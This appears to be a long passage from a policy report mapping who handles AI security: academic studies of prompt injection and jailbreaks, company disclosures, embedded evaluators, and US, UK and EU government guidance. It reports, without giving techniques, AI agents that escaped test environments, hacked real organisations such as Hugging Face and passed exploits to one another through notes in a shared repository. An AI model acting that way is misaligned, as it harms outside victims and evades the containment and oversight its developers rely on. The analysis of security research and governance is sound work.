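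The researchers found a similar mismatch in the number of queries. In eight of 11 papers on black-box evasion, the attacks needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 4.8% of respondents reported a limit in that range. The gap is smaller than these figures suggest, because an attack that needs 500 queries also works on a system with no query limit. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that about 29% of the systems allowed at least 100 queries.

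The survey probably understates some risks. People who skipped a question still count in the total, which lowers the percentages. Respondents could report only the access they knew about, so stolen weights don't appear. Also, 48.1% of respondents took models from third parties and trained them further. If the starting model is public, an attacker can study it closely even when the finished weights are secret, so white-box research may matter to more than 4.1% of these systems.

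Most of the respondents' companies were in Europe or North America, and the researchers did not send the questionnaire to people who said they worked only with tools such as ChatGPT. The results therefore describe companies that worked on models themselves in 2023 and are a weak guide to products built on a provider's language model today.

### Language models and agents as targets

Many academics now study commercial language models, which they can reach only through the same interface as any customer, so their access has become more like an ordinary attacker's. But Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the research has become less rigorous. Two of the paper's four authors work at Anthropic and two at ETH Zurich.

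Attacks on language models are harder to study than the older attacks on image classifiers. With images, a researcher could limit the attacker to changing each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range, and then count the wrong labels. With a language model, the attacker can write anything, and "harmful" output has no formal definition. Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an attack succeeded, but these judges make mistakes and may be open to attack. People still find stronger attacks by hand than automated methods do, so a defence that survives an automated test may fail against a patient person. Companies also update closed models without notice, which can make it impossible to repeat an experiment.

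*Chasing Shadows* checked its 72 papers for nine such pitfalls and found at least one in every paper. The papers discussed only 15.7% of these cases. More than a fifth drew conclusions about some models from tests on others, and more than a fifth didn't identify the exact model version they used. The version matters because, in its own experiments, *Chasing Shadows* found that a model's resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get round its safeguards) changed from one version to another. Finding a pitfall in every paper sounds worse than it is, because the count includes likely and partial cases, and some pitfalls are hard to avoid when a company won't disclose its training data.

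Research on agents now includes realistic tasks, but usually in artificial settings. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) tested prompt injection on commercial models in simulated workplaces with fictional people and records. It did not attack any agent in production, which protected real users but means the results don't show how a company's other safeguards would have affected the attack. *Bridging AI and Software Security* (2025) criticises agent research for testing attacks in isolation when real breaches combine several steps.

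A public competition tested AI agents against far more attackers than most laboratories could assemble. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports more than 271,000 attempts by 464 participants against 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. However, the attackers could see the whole conversation, which someone who plants text on a web page normally can't.

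There is also a mismatch in defences, though it is smaller than *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) suggests. The study compared 59 papers with 21 agent products.

| Type of defence | Papers | Products that use it |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on what the agent can reach | 4 | 16 |
| A person approves individual actions | 5 | 15 |
| Rules written by the user | 13 | 14 |
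| The user labels which data to trust | 8 | 0 |
| A model checks actions against the user's request | 5 | 0 |

Wang and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that academics favour defences that nobody deploys and neglect the ones in use. The three types in use have 22 papers, while the two that none of the 21 products has adopted have 13. The most studied type, rules written by the user, is in 14 products. Still, 13 papers is a lot of work on unused methods. Approval by a person has only five papers, although 15 products rely on it and users who face dozens of approval requests tend to click through them.

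### The case for studying unrealistic attackers

Assuming an attacker who knows everything helps researchers find the limits of a defence. If a defence holds against someone who has the weights and knows how the defence works, it should also hold against someone with the same goal and less knowledge. But a successful white-box attack doesn't prove that an outsider could repeat it. The 60% figure is therefore a problem only when authors or readers treat such a result as a measure of everyday risk.

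Although Rando and colleagues criticize the field, they defend artificial problems for this reason. They see little hope of solving the less well-defined problems of language model security if researchers can't solve a narrow problem with exact rules. They want each paper to state whether it aims to expose a real vulnerability or to advance scientific understanding, and reviewers to judge it accordingly. They also warn that newer models may resist typical attacks better while remaining almost as weak against the worst ones, which matters for any system where an attacker can keep trying.

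Defenders of this research also point out that attacks once limited to the laboratory can later appear in practice. Indirect prompt injection, which reaches a model through material it retrieves, is a good test of this argument. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) credits Greshake and colleagues with extending prompt injection to retrieved material. Later researchers mostly tested it under controlled conditions.

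*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari et al., 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 collection for indirect prompt injections and confirmed 12,075 cases on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million. Website operators were responsible for about 81% of these cases. Some wanted to keep AI systems from using their content or to detect automated visitors, and others wanted to improve their reputation in AI-generated answers, so many of the cases were not attacks in the usual sense.

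The team also ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages containing such instructions. Smaller models reading plain text followed the instructions most often, at most 8% of the time. The rate fell to about 1% or less when the models received the page with its structure intact.

Indirect prompt injection is clearly being attempted outside the laboratory, so it is not just an academic concern. The evidence that it works on deployed systems is weaker, because these trials tested models in a controlled setting rather than finished products. The search also relied on known phrases, so it would have missed subtler attempts, which may be more effective. For someone mapping responsibilities, the academic work gave good early warning of this type of attack but was a poor guide to how often it would occur or succeed.

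### Who pays and who grants access

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) invests more than $700 million a year in AI research of all kinds, according to its *Super Intelligence* page, which gives no separate figure for security. In Britain, the government's AI Security Institute also funds outside researchers. Paris Peace Forum (2026) estimates that philanthropists give about one dollar to AI safety and security research for every 400 that commercial investors put into advancing AI capabilities, and that almost none of the philanthropic money reaches work where AI and cybersecurity meet. The estimate leaves out public grants and what companies spend on their own security research.

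Defence agencies fund research that fits their own priorities. DARPA, the US military's research agency, is developing a programme called AI Forge with NSF and CAISI, the US government's AI testing and standards centre. DARPA (2026) lists adversarial robustness, or resistance to deliberate attack, among its three research areas, and says the work should meet needs "unique to national security" rather than duplicate what companies already do. According to DARPA's *AI Forge* announcement, universities will lead the projects, with access to companies' models and computing power. A forum of companies, universities and government bodies will choose, fund and manage the projects.

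DARPA states in its request for ideas from universities that a workshop with eight leading AI companies had already defined the research challenges. This arrangement could give academics access to models and computing that they couldn't afford, but it also lets companies influence which weaknesses academics look for. A map of responsibilities should record both the access and the influence.

Outside such programmes, researchers can download an open model and test it as they like on their own machines. For a closed model, they depend on the provider, which sets the terms of use and can change the model during a study. *Beyond Instruction Override* was conducted under providers' commercial terms.

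A university post does not give researchers a legal right to test another organisation's system. Computer misuse laws generally depend on whether the owner authorised the access, and protection for well-meaning researchers varies by country. The legal risk and the danger to people who rely on these systems are probably two reasons why academics run so few studies on systems in real use.

Companies also help to set priorities through expert meetings. In April 2026 the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, held a two-day meeting on research priorities for securing AI. NSF requested the meeting (D'Amico, *Securing AI Systems*, 2026) and paid for it with a $250,000 grant that also covers a paper on research priorities (NSF, *EAGER* award record). The agenda lists 18 panellists, nine from companies and seven from universities (National Academies, *Securing AI Systems*,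 2026). The panel on securing agents had nobody from a university. Three of the 18 panellists came from Microsoft and one from Meta, but none came from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI.

The programme included a whole session on defining AI security, so experts had still not settled the field's boundaries in 2026. Another speaker's talk was titled "Why we need to shorten research cycles". Shorter cycles are needed because a company may replace a model before a paper about it appears.

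### Questions to ask of an academic source

Before using a university paper as evidence on a map, it helps to ask:

- What did the attacker know, and what could they change?
- Do outsiders have that access to the systems on the map? The organisations that run those systems can answer the same questions that Grosse and colleagues asked.
- What exactly did the authors test? It could be a product in use, a company's model, an open model standing in for it, or a simulation. The version and date belong in the record too.
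- What counted as success, and who or what judged it?
- Who paid for the work and supplied the model, and could they influence the question or delay publication?
- Has anyone outside the research group used the defence, and who maintains it? If nobody does, the paper is evidence that the university can do the research, but the map should not show the security task as done.

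## AI companies and security firms: what they publish and what they keep private

Companies know much of what academic researchers have to guess at, such as how people attack systems in real use and how often the defences fail. They publish only some of this, and what they release depends partly on what they sell. A map should therefore separate the developers of frontier models (the most capable at any given time), the large technology firms that sell AI through the cloud, and the firms that sell AI security. A company can belong to more than one group. Google, for example, builds frontier models and rents out computing, so it is safer to label each document by the business it serves than to give the company a single label.

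The same few types of output turn up across the groups, and each has typical omissions.

| Type of output | What it offers | What it usually omits |
|---|---|---|
| Research paper | A method and its test results | Whether the company uses the method in its products |
| System card | Tests of a new model, published at release | Attacks on the model after release |
| Threat report | Cases of misuse or attack that the company found | Cases it missed or chose to withhold |
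| Security framework | Advice on securing a whole AI system | Measurements of how well the advice works |
| Open-source tool | Code that anyone can run and inspect | Defences the company keeps for itself |
| Bug bounty | A reward for reporting flaws | How many reports arrived, and how many led to a fix |

### What developers can see

When a developer runs a model on its own servers, every prompt passes through them, including attackers' prompts. The developer also holds the weights, so its staff can run white-box tests that outsiders can't. A developer that lets people download the weights sees much less of what attackers do, because they can run the model on their own machines.

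OpenAI publishes records of some software flaws in its products through CVE, a public list that gives each known vulnerability an identifier so that everyone fixing it can refer to the same flaw. The company has the authority to assign these identifiers for its own products (OpenAI, 2025). Its policy covers flaws discovered outside its standard internal security processes, so flaws that its staff find through those processes can stay off the list. OpenAI also makes the first decision on whether a flaw reported by an outsider belongs on the list.

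OpenAI also runs a bug bounty for security flaws. The trade publication SecurityBrief describes a separate public channel for abuse and safety risks, including prompt injection. The second channel is useful because ordinary bounties focus on faults such as broken logins or exposed data, and a successful prompt injection may involve no faulty code.

Developers give two main reasons for keeping other information private. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing and training. These reasons deserve different treatment because keeping information from attackers benefits the public as well as the company, while keeping it from rivals may benefit only the company. A company may also withhold information to avoid embarrassment, and readers usually can't tell which reason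 explains a redaction.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how much can depend on what a company leaves out. Part of the report covers how much AI has sped up the company's own research. This isn't strictly AI security, but METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, was able to read both the public and private versions. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI had not yet made research twice as fast. In the private version, the central estimate of the speed-up was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

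The public wording matched Anthropic's central estimate, but readers couldn't tell how close that estimate was to two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. METR also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

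### Frameworks from cloud companies

Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell access to AI models along with the computers that run them. Their customers need to know how to set up these services securely, so the companies publish a lot of practical advice. The documents that Martinez del Rincon and colleagues collected up to 2023 include an Amazon cloud framework with a section on security, a Google framework for building and deploying AI systems, and a Microsoft guide to threat modelling. Microsoft also released Counterfit, a tool that automates security tests of AI systems.

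Martinez del Rincon and colleagues found that company white papers covered development, deployment and security in production, but relied on theoretical analysis instead of experiments. Most of the industry's open-source tools helped people find weaknesses but did little to defend against them. A company that followed this advice would have a sensible list of tasks, but little evidence of how much each one reduced its risk.

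Cloud companies also have a commercial reason to recommend controls that customers can switch on in the company's own cloud. A customer who already uses Amazon needs advice about Amazon's settings. But that advice is less suitable as a map of responsibilities, because the company that writes the framework also decides where its own duties end and the customer's begin. One way to test such a framework is to imagine following it on a competitor's cloud. Controls that no longer make sense there are product instructions, and the customer's contract is a better guide to who has to do what.

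Bug bounties at these companies are voluntary too, and can change quickly. SecurityWeek reports that Google has temporarily stopped accepting product vulnerability reports through its reward programme for open-source software. A map that lists a bounty as a safeguard should therefore include the bounty's scope and the date someone last checked that it was open.

### Security firms and the size of the threat

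Security firms publish frameworks, surveys, test results and descriptions of new attacks. They often know more about attackers than their customers do, and many of their warnings are correct. But they sell more when a threat looks large, and even more when a law, standard or contract requires the service they offer.

Cisco, which sells networking and security products, published its own framework in December 2025. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) lists 19 goals an attacker might have, 40 techniques and 112 more detailed variants. A security team could plan tests from the list, for example by picking the goals that would most harm its business and checking the techniques under each.

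The report is less reliable when it compares Cisco's framework with MITRE ATLAS, NIST's classification of attacks, OWASP's lists, and all other industry frameworks combined. Cisco's framework gets a "Yes" on all seven dimensions, and none of the others gets more than one. Cisco chose the dimensions, which include content safety (harmful or toxic output) and "unified integration". MITRE ATLAS gets a "No" on both, but it is a catalogue of attack techniques and was not designed to cover either. The ratings also show whether a framework covers a topic, but not how well it does so.

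Chang and colleagues also cite Cisco's own research, in which only 29% of companies said they were fully equipped against AI threats. A careful head of security might hesitate to call any company "fully" equipped, and the figure doesn't separate companies with a few weaknesses from those with almost no protection. A salesperson could still easily present it as proof that 71% are exposed.

Gekker and colleagues' research agenda includes an unusually specific conflict-of-interest statement. It lists four recommendations that could expand the market for the services of Irregular, the testing firm where three of the authors work: specifications for top-tier red-teaming (authorised attacks that test a system), auditing protocols, public-private partnerships for investment in security, and wider security standards. Two of the three co-founded the company and hold equity in it. The agenda's proposals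 on managing AI agents similarly match the business of Watertight AI, the start-up that a fourth author co-founded.

The authors relied on peer review by RAND, a research organisation, to manage these conflicts. The reviewers had no financial interest in organisations that the recommendations could affect, and they read the full conflict statement before starting. RAND asked them whether the interviews, workshop or scoring could have favoured companies with a stake in the recommendations, and whether the evidence supported them.

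This is a good safeguard, and better than a disclosure alone, because it gives someone the job of looking for bias. But Irregular's researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop, and by the time reviewers see a paper they can criticise such choices but not easily undo them. Gekker and colleagues say that the experts they consulted chose and ranked the priorities, placing red-teaming specifications second for cost-effectiveness. That reduces the authors' influence over the result but doesn't remove it, since the design of an interview can affect the answers. RAND also employs four of the authors, so the review was independent of the companies but not of the project. The statement doesn't mention Palo Alto Networks, a large security company that employs another author.

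The recommendations may still be right. ETSI's standard, for instance, only recommends that developers use independent testers. Requiring them to do so could well improve security and would also bring testing firms more customers. A recommendation to make this a requirement is easier to trust if people with nothing to sell have separately reached the same conclusion.

### What companies disclose now

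The few company reports of attacks on deployed systems that the Belfast team found, up to the end of 2023, described attacks by researchers and red teams, not by criminals or spies. Meta described its own red team's findings, and Google DeepMind's researchers carried out the attack on ChatGPT themselves. The security firm NCC Group published a paper on practical attacks, but tested them in experiments.

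Developers now disclose much more. OpenAI publishes CVE records and accepts reports of prompt injection. Anthropic issued risk reports in February and August 2026 and let METR review parts of both. Much of the recent news has been about the companies' own AI agents, especially after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, says that from late August new cases of agents exceeding their instructions came to light every week or two. Companies may have disclosed some of these cases reluctantly.

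The gap that the Belfast team found has narrowed but not closed. A CVE record describes a flaw but isn't required to include whether anyone exploited it. Bug bounties mostly bring in reports from good-faith researchers. Reports about rogue agents describe what a company's models did to others, but a map of AI security also has to cover attacks on the models. It is still hard to learn from these sources how often outsiders attack deployed systems, or how often they succeed.

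In August, the evaluator METR (2026) published one of the more useful disclosures of this kind, describing two attacks on its own systems. In March, attackers stole a key for using public AI models and spent a substantial amount of METR's credits. In May, attackers probed its public infrastructure and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. Although METR published the account months after the attacks, it described what the attackers tried, what they got and its own mistakes. METR depends on AI companies trusting it with their secrets, so it had its own commercial reasons to say nothing.

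### Outside assessors inside the companies

Before 2026, outside testers usually examined a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, and others depend more on the company's monitoring and procedures than on the model. Apollo's example is the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development than a final test would have covered. Apollo had something to gain, since it wanted this kind of work for itself and its website advertises a product called Watcher. The argument is still strong, because nobody can judge a company's internal monitoring by testing a finished model from outside.

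In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. According to Сизов, six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic also encouraged its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. The company also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

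OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the controls on them. METR will set its own priorities as it looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's internal tests detect problems such as deception. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

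OpenAI chose all four, as Anthropic chose METR. The terms on redaction and publication vary more. Сизов reports METR's October terms with Anthropic, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms with OpenAI. The other two rows come from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

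| Assessment | What the company may redact | What the assessor may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, October terms | Narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture | Its own assessments, with comments on whether the redactions were justified |
| METR's November report on research speed at Anthropic | Any non-public information | Its main conclusions, and whether its findings depended on redacted evidence |
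| Apollo Research at OpenAI | It may request the removal of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Two reports, which can use what staff said only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can prove it independently |
| Transluce at OpenAI | It may request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information | Results for released models only |

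Transluce's terms are the most fully described. OpenAI must approve each team member and decides whether to grant any extra access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs. Disputes can go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted findings. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

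OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but agrees that it falls short of Altman's pledge.

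Payment is another weak point in evaluators' independence. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it, and that Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. Goodfire is even harder to treat as independent. Mowshowitz compares its role to contract work and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion but Goodfire turned OpenAI down.

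*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to act as a check on it, and that Anthropic could withdraw METR's authority at any time. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Anthropic has compared the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, although a bank can't choose its regulator or end the inspection.

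Gyges is right that METR lacks power, but METR's published work shows more independence than Gyges allows. METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's evidence and disagreed with the company about the early warning threshold. However, it can't make Anthropic act on its findings, and it can't show the public everything behind them.

The November report illustrates the second problem. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR sensibly added a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. When a committee of the British Parliament asked about the redactions, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), refused to supply the missing information because it was commercially sensitive and could help other AI developers move faster. White accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify,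 so even the committee had to rely on METR's judgment.

A map of AI security should also record what these assessors examine. OpenAI's first assessments cover whether models behave as their developers intend (alignment) and safeguards during training and internal use. These topics fit the wide definition of AI security, which includes the containment of agents. The assessments don't test whether a thief could copy the weights or an outsider could plant instructions in a customer's email, so the presence of an embedded assessor isn't evidence that anyone independent has checked the defences against those attacks.

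### How to read a company source

The first step is to write down what the company measured, in plainer words than it used. A claim that a product "stops prompt injection" may mean that it blocked a fixed set of known attacks on one day. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February 2026 risk report in this way. The report had concluded that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research, based partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR found that the survey was too small, that its questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

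METR nevertheless agreed with the conclusion, because later tests and the lack of public reports of such automation supported it. A company's conclusion can be right even when its report doesn't establish it, and a map should then cite the better evidence instead of the report.

The next question is who could repeat the work. Anyone can run an open-source tool or compare Cisco's ratings with the frameworks it rated. Other researchers may be able to repeat some of Transluce's tests, since it will publish results only for released models. Nobody outside Anthropic and METR can repeat the November analysis. A more basic difficulty, raised by Cotra (2026) in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, is that companies don't yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. For example, an auditor can check whether a company tested its model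 every month as promised, but can't check whether the model is "safe" without a definition of the word.

It also helps to look for what is missing. Reports on attacks usually omit the total number of attempts, the period covered, the attacks that succeeded and the systems excluded. If a threat report describes ten cases, it matters whether the company found them among a hundred suspicious accounts or a million. When outside testers leave something out, their contract may explain the omission better than their results do. OpenAI has described the confidentiality and publication terms for its outside testers, and such terms are worth reading before treating silence on a subject as good news.

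Finally, it helps to work out who would profit if readers believed the claim, and to name the product, contract or rule that would become more valuable, as the Irregular paper does. Readers can then look for the same finding from someone without that interest, or for an admission against the organization's interest. METR's account of its exposed access point is such an admission, so it is more believable than a statement that its security is excellent.

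A company's description of its own safeguards is enough to record on the map that it can do a task. Recording that it actually does the work should require something an outsider has been able to check, such as a published fix for a reported flaw or an assessor's report that sets out its evidence.

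## Governments and national technical authorities: advice, testing and the limits of their power

AI companies' claims need outside checking, and public bodies could do some of it. Several already test models before release, but most public bodies can only advise AI companies. The American and British agencies with the most expertise depend on developers to give them access, while the bodies that can issue orders mostly issue them to government departments or operators of essential services.

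### Six kinds of power

A public body can advise, test, fund, warn possible victims about currently active attackers by sharing intelligence, issue orders, or punish through fines or prosecution. Many bodies have a given power over some groups but not others, so a map should record whom each power applies to.

| Body | What it mainly does | Whom it can compel |
|---|---|---|
| NCSC (UK) | Advises, shares intelligence, helps with incidents | Nobody |
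| AI Security Institute (UK) | Tests models, does research and funds it | Nobody |
| NIST, including CAISSI (US) | Writes guidance, tests models | No AI company |
| CISA (US) | Advises, shares intelligence, issues directives | Civilian federal agencies |
| NSA's AI security centre (US) | Advises, shares intelligence | No AI company |
| ENISA (EU) | Advises, prepares certification schemes | Nobody |
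| AI Office (EU) | Supervises developers of general-purpose models | Those developers, through the European Commission |
| BSI (Germany) | Advises, certifies, supervises operators | Operators covered by network security law |

In Britain, the NCSC leaves enforcement to the regulators it advises. The AI Security Institute, which is part of DSIT, tests frontier models and publishes research on them. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that the institute wants to work out good practice with developers, which could later inform formal standards, and isn't seeking to mandate requirements. The document followed the Prime Minister's commitment in September to work towards principles and standards for the secure development of the most capable systems.

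NIST, part of the Commerce Department, does similar work in the United States. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft of its classification of attacks with a new index for attacks on agents, and invited comments until 18 December. Its testing centre, CAISSI, deals with the models themselves. In *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), NIST asks for comments on a CAISSI draft about measuring uplift, the extra ability a person gains from using AI. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's new term for AI.) According to Kelley's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026), NIST has a separate platform for grading models in selected areas with exclusive test data.

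The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps to protect civilian government and critical infrastructure such as power and water. It can issue Binding Operational Directives, which civilian federal agencies must follow but which are only advice to everyone else, including private water companies. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), a bulletin of 1 December, warns of attackers who use AI agents to automate their intrusions. CISA had responded to numerous such incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations. The bulletin urges all organisations to patch their software promptly and refers them to Binding Operational Directive 26-04 for deciding what to patch first. On a map of responsibilities, the bulletin belongs under AI-enabled threats, because the targets are ordinary networks.

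The National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, set up its AI security centre in September 2023, according to Industrial Cyber's *New NSA guidance identifies need to update AI systems*. The centre's web page, *Super Intelligence Security Center*, says its mission is to promote secure AI in national security systems and in the companies that supply the military. The page defines AI security as protecting AI systems from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing". This is close to the strict definition of the term, since poisoning makes a system learn the wrong thing, prompt injection makes it do the wrong thing, and extraction makes it reveal what it shouldn't.

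ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, advises governments and prepares certification schemes, which are usually voluntary for companies. The EU AI Office, by contrast, is part of the European Commission, which can demand information from developers of general-purpose models, order changes and impose fines under the AI Act. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) publishes non-binding guides to attacks on language models, but it also supervises operators of important services under network security law. A hospital group that runs an AI system may therefore be accountable to BSI for its network security but free to ignore BSI's advice on AI.

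Governments can prosecute attackers. In June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409) directed the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers. This may deter some criminals, but it doesn't require anyone to protect a model.

### Joint guidance, from builders to frontier laboratories

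Most of the AI security advice that governments publish comes from several agencies working together. Over three years, its main audience has moved from organisations that build AI systems to those that use agents, and then to the laboratories that train the most capable models.

The NCSC and CISA led work on *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, which agencies from 18 countries, including Germany's BSI, endorsed in November 2023. The guidelines mainly address providers, including companies that build products on somebody else's model. They ask providers to consider security during design, development, deployment and operation, and to take responsibility for their customers' security. For example, a provider should choose safe default settings instead of expecting each customer to find and change unsafe ones. The guidelines, which later informed ETSI's standard, are voluntary.

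Agencies then issued guidance on particular topics. In April 2024, NSA published advice on deploying AI systems that someone else has built. Risk and Resilience Hub's *Guidance systems NSA releases new guidelines to boost AI system security* identifies the intended readers as owners of national security systems and military suppliers. NSA also lists joint guidance from May 2025 on protecting AI data, and from December 2025 on using AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment.

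The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), published on 30 April, lists six agencies as authors: the Canadian Centre, the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre, CISA, NSA, and the national cyber security centres of New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance is for governments, critical infrastructure and industry, and is unusually cautious. It advises organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and to consider whether they could drop a repetitive process instead of automating it.

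The guidance sorts the risks into five groups. An agent with too many privileges makes any compromise worse. Poor design and configuration can create weaknesses before the agent starts work. The agent may behave in ways its owner didn't intend. Connections between agents and tools give attackers more places to get in. Opaque decisions make it hard to trace who is accountable for a mistake. NSA (2026) says organisations are "encouraged" to adopt the protections.

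A company that fully followed the advice would not use agents for much of the work that vendors sell them for. Many companies probably won't follow it that strictly, and the agencies can't make them. The US government is also under pressure to adopt AI quickly. In June, a presidential memorandum directed the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The memorandum also requires the systems to be reliable and controllable, so it doesn't contradict the April guidance, but following both will be difficult.

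*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, October 2026) is for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. CAISSI wrote it with NSA's AI security centre and CISA. It sets out ten voluntary practices for preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting incidents. It covers agents that exceed their instructions but not actions that an outside attacker caused, so it falls mainly under the wider definition of AI security.

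*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all said that summer that their models had left test environments and hacked real organisations or websites. Some of the practices address what went wrong. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers traced the Hugging Face break-in to early May, when agents struggling with their tasks began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The notes grew into a kind of message board, where the agents shared partial exploits and handed over work.

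The October guidance tells developers to keep communication between agents to intended channels and, where possible, to discard each computing environment after one use. Agents should reach the network only through a monitored gateway, preferably with a list of permitted destinations. Developers should also assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the setup. Before relying on these controls, developers should have both people and AI systems try to break them, using AI only where an agent that went out of bounds couldn't harm a critical system.

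Developers should also agree in advance how serious different types of incident are, rehearse their response, give outsiders a way to report problems, and work with independent auditors. Johnson adds that senior executives should be personally involved in deciding whether to pause or restart a project.

The last three practices ask developers to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) argues that the document still leaves victims dangerously exposed. The criticism is fair on one important point, because a company whose systems an agent has entered may need the developer's records to find out what the agent took, and voluntary guidance gives it no right to them.

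Government advice has also not yet settled who should do what when several companies are involved. More than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on AI incidents in May 2026. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which announced the workshop's report in November, lists clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as future work.

### Voluntary testing and the September pact

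The US government has three overlapping arrangements with the companies that build frontier models: testing agreements (SecureWorld, *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews*), a review framework (Nolan) and a voluntary safety pact (TechSpot, *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*, 2026).

| Arrangement | What companies agree to | What the public may not see |
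|---|---|---|
| Testing agreements with CAISSI and its predecessors | Access to models before release | How the tests were done and what they found |
| Review framework, August 2026 | Up to 30 days of government access to the most capable closed models | The framework, the threshold and the list of partners with early access |
| Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, September 2026 | Internal controls and outside auditors | The auditors' findings |

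The testing agreements are the best established. Anthropic and OpenAI signed first, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined later. By then the centre had completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models. SecureWorld reports that developers sometimes supply versions with weaker safeguards so that testers can see what the models can do. Outside researchers would rarely get such access. But the Congressional Research Service notes that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests, so an outsider may know that a model was assessed without learning the results.

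Executive Order 14409 created the August framework. Under the order, the director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", organisations that get it early to help protect critical infrastructure. The order expressly rules out using the scheme to create a mandatory licence.

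According to Nolan, leading AI companies agreed to the framework at a White House meeting in early August, but the administration does not plan to publish it. The framework appears to exclude models whose weights anyone can download, including Chinese models that worry US officials. Officials also reportedly asked companies to submit models as close to launch as possible. The review would therefore miss incidents during development, which is the weakness Apollo Research sees in late testing.

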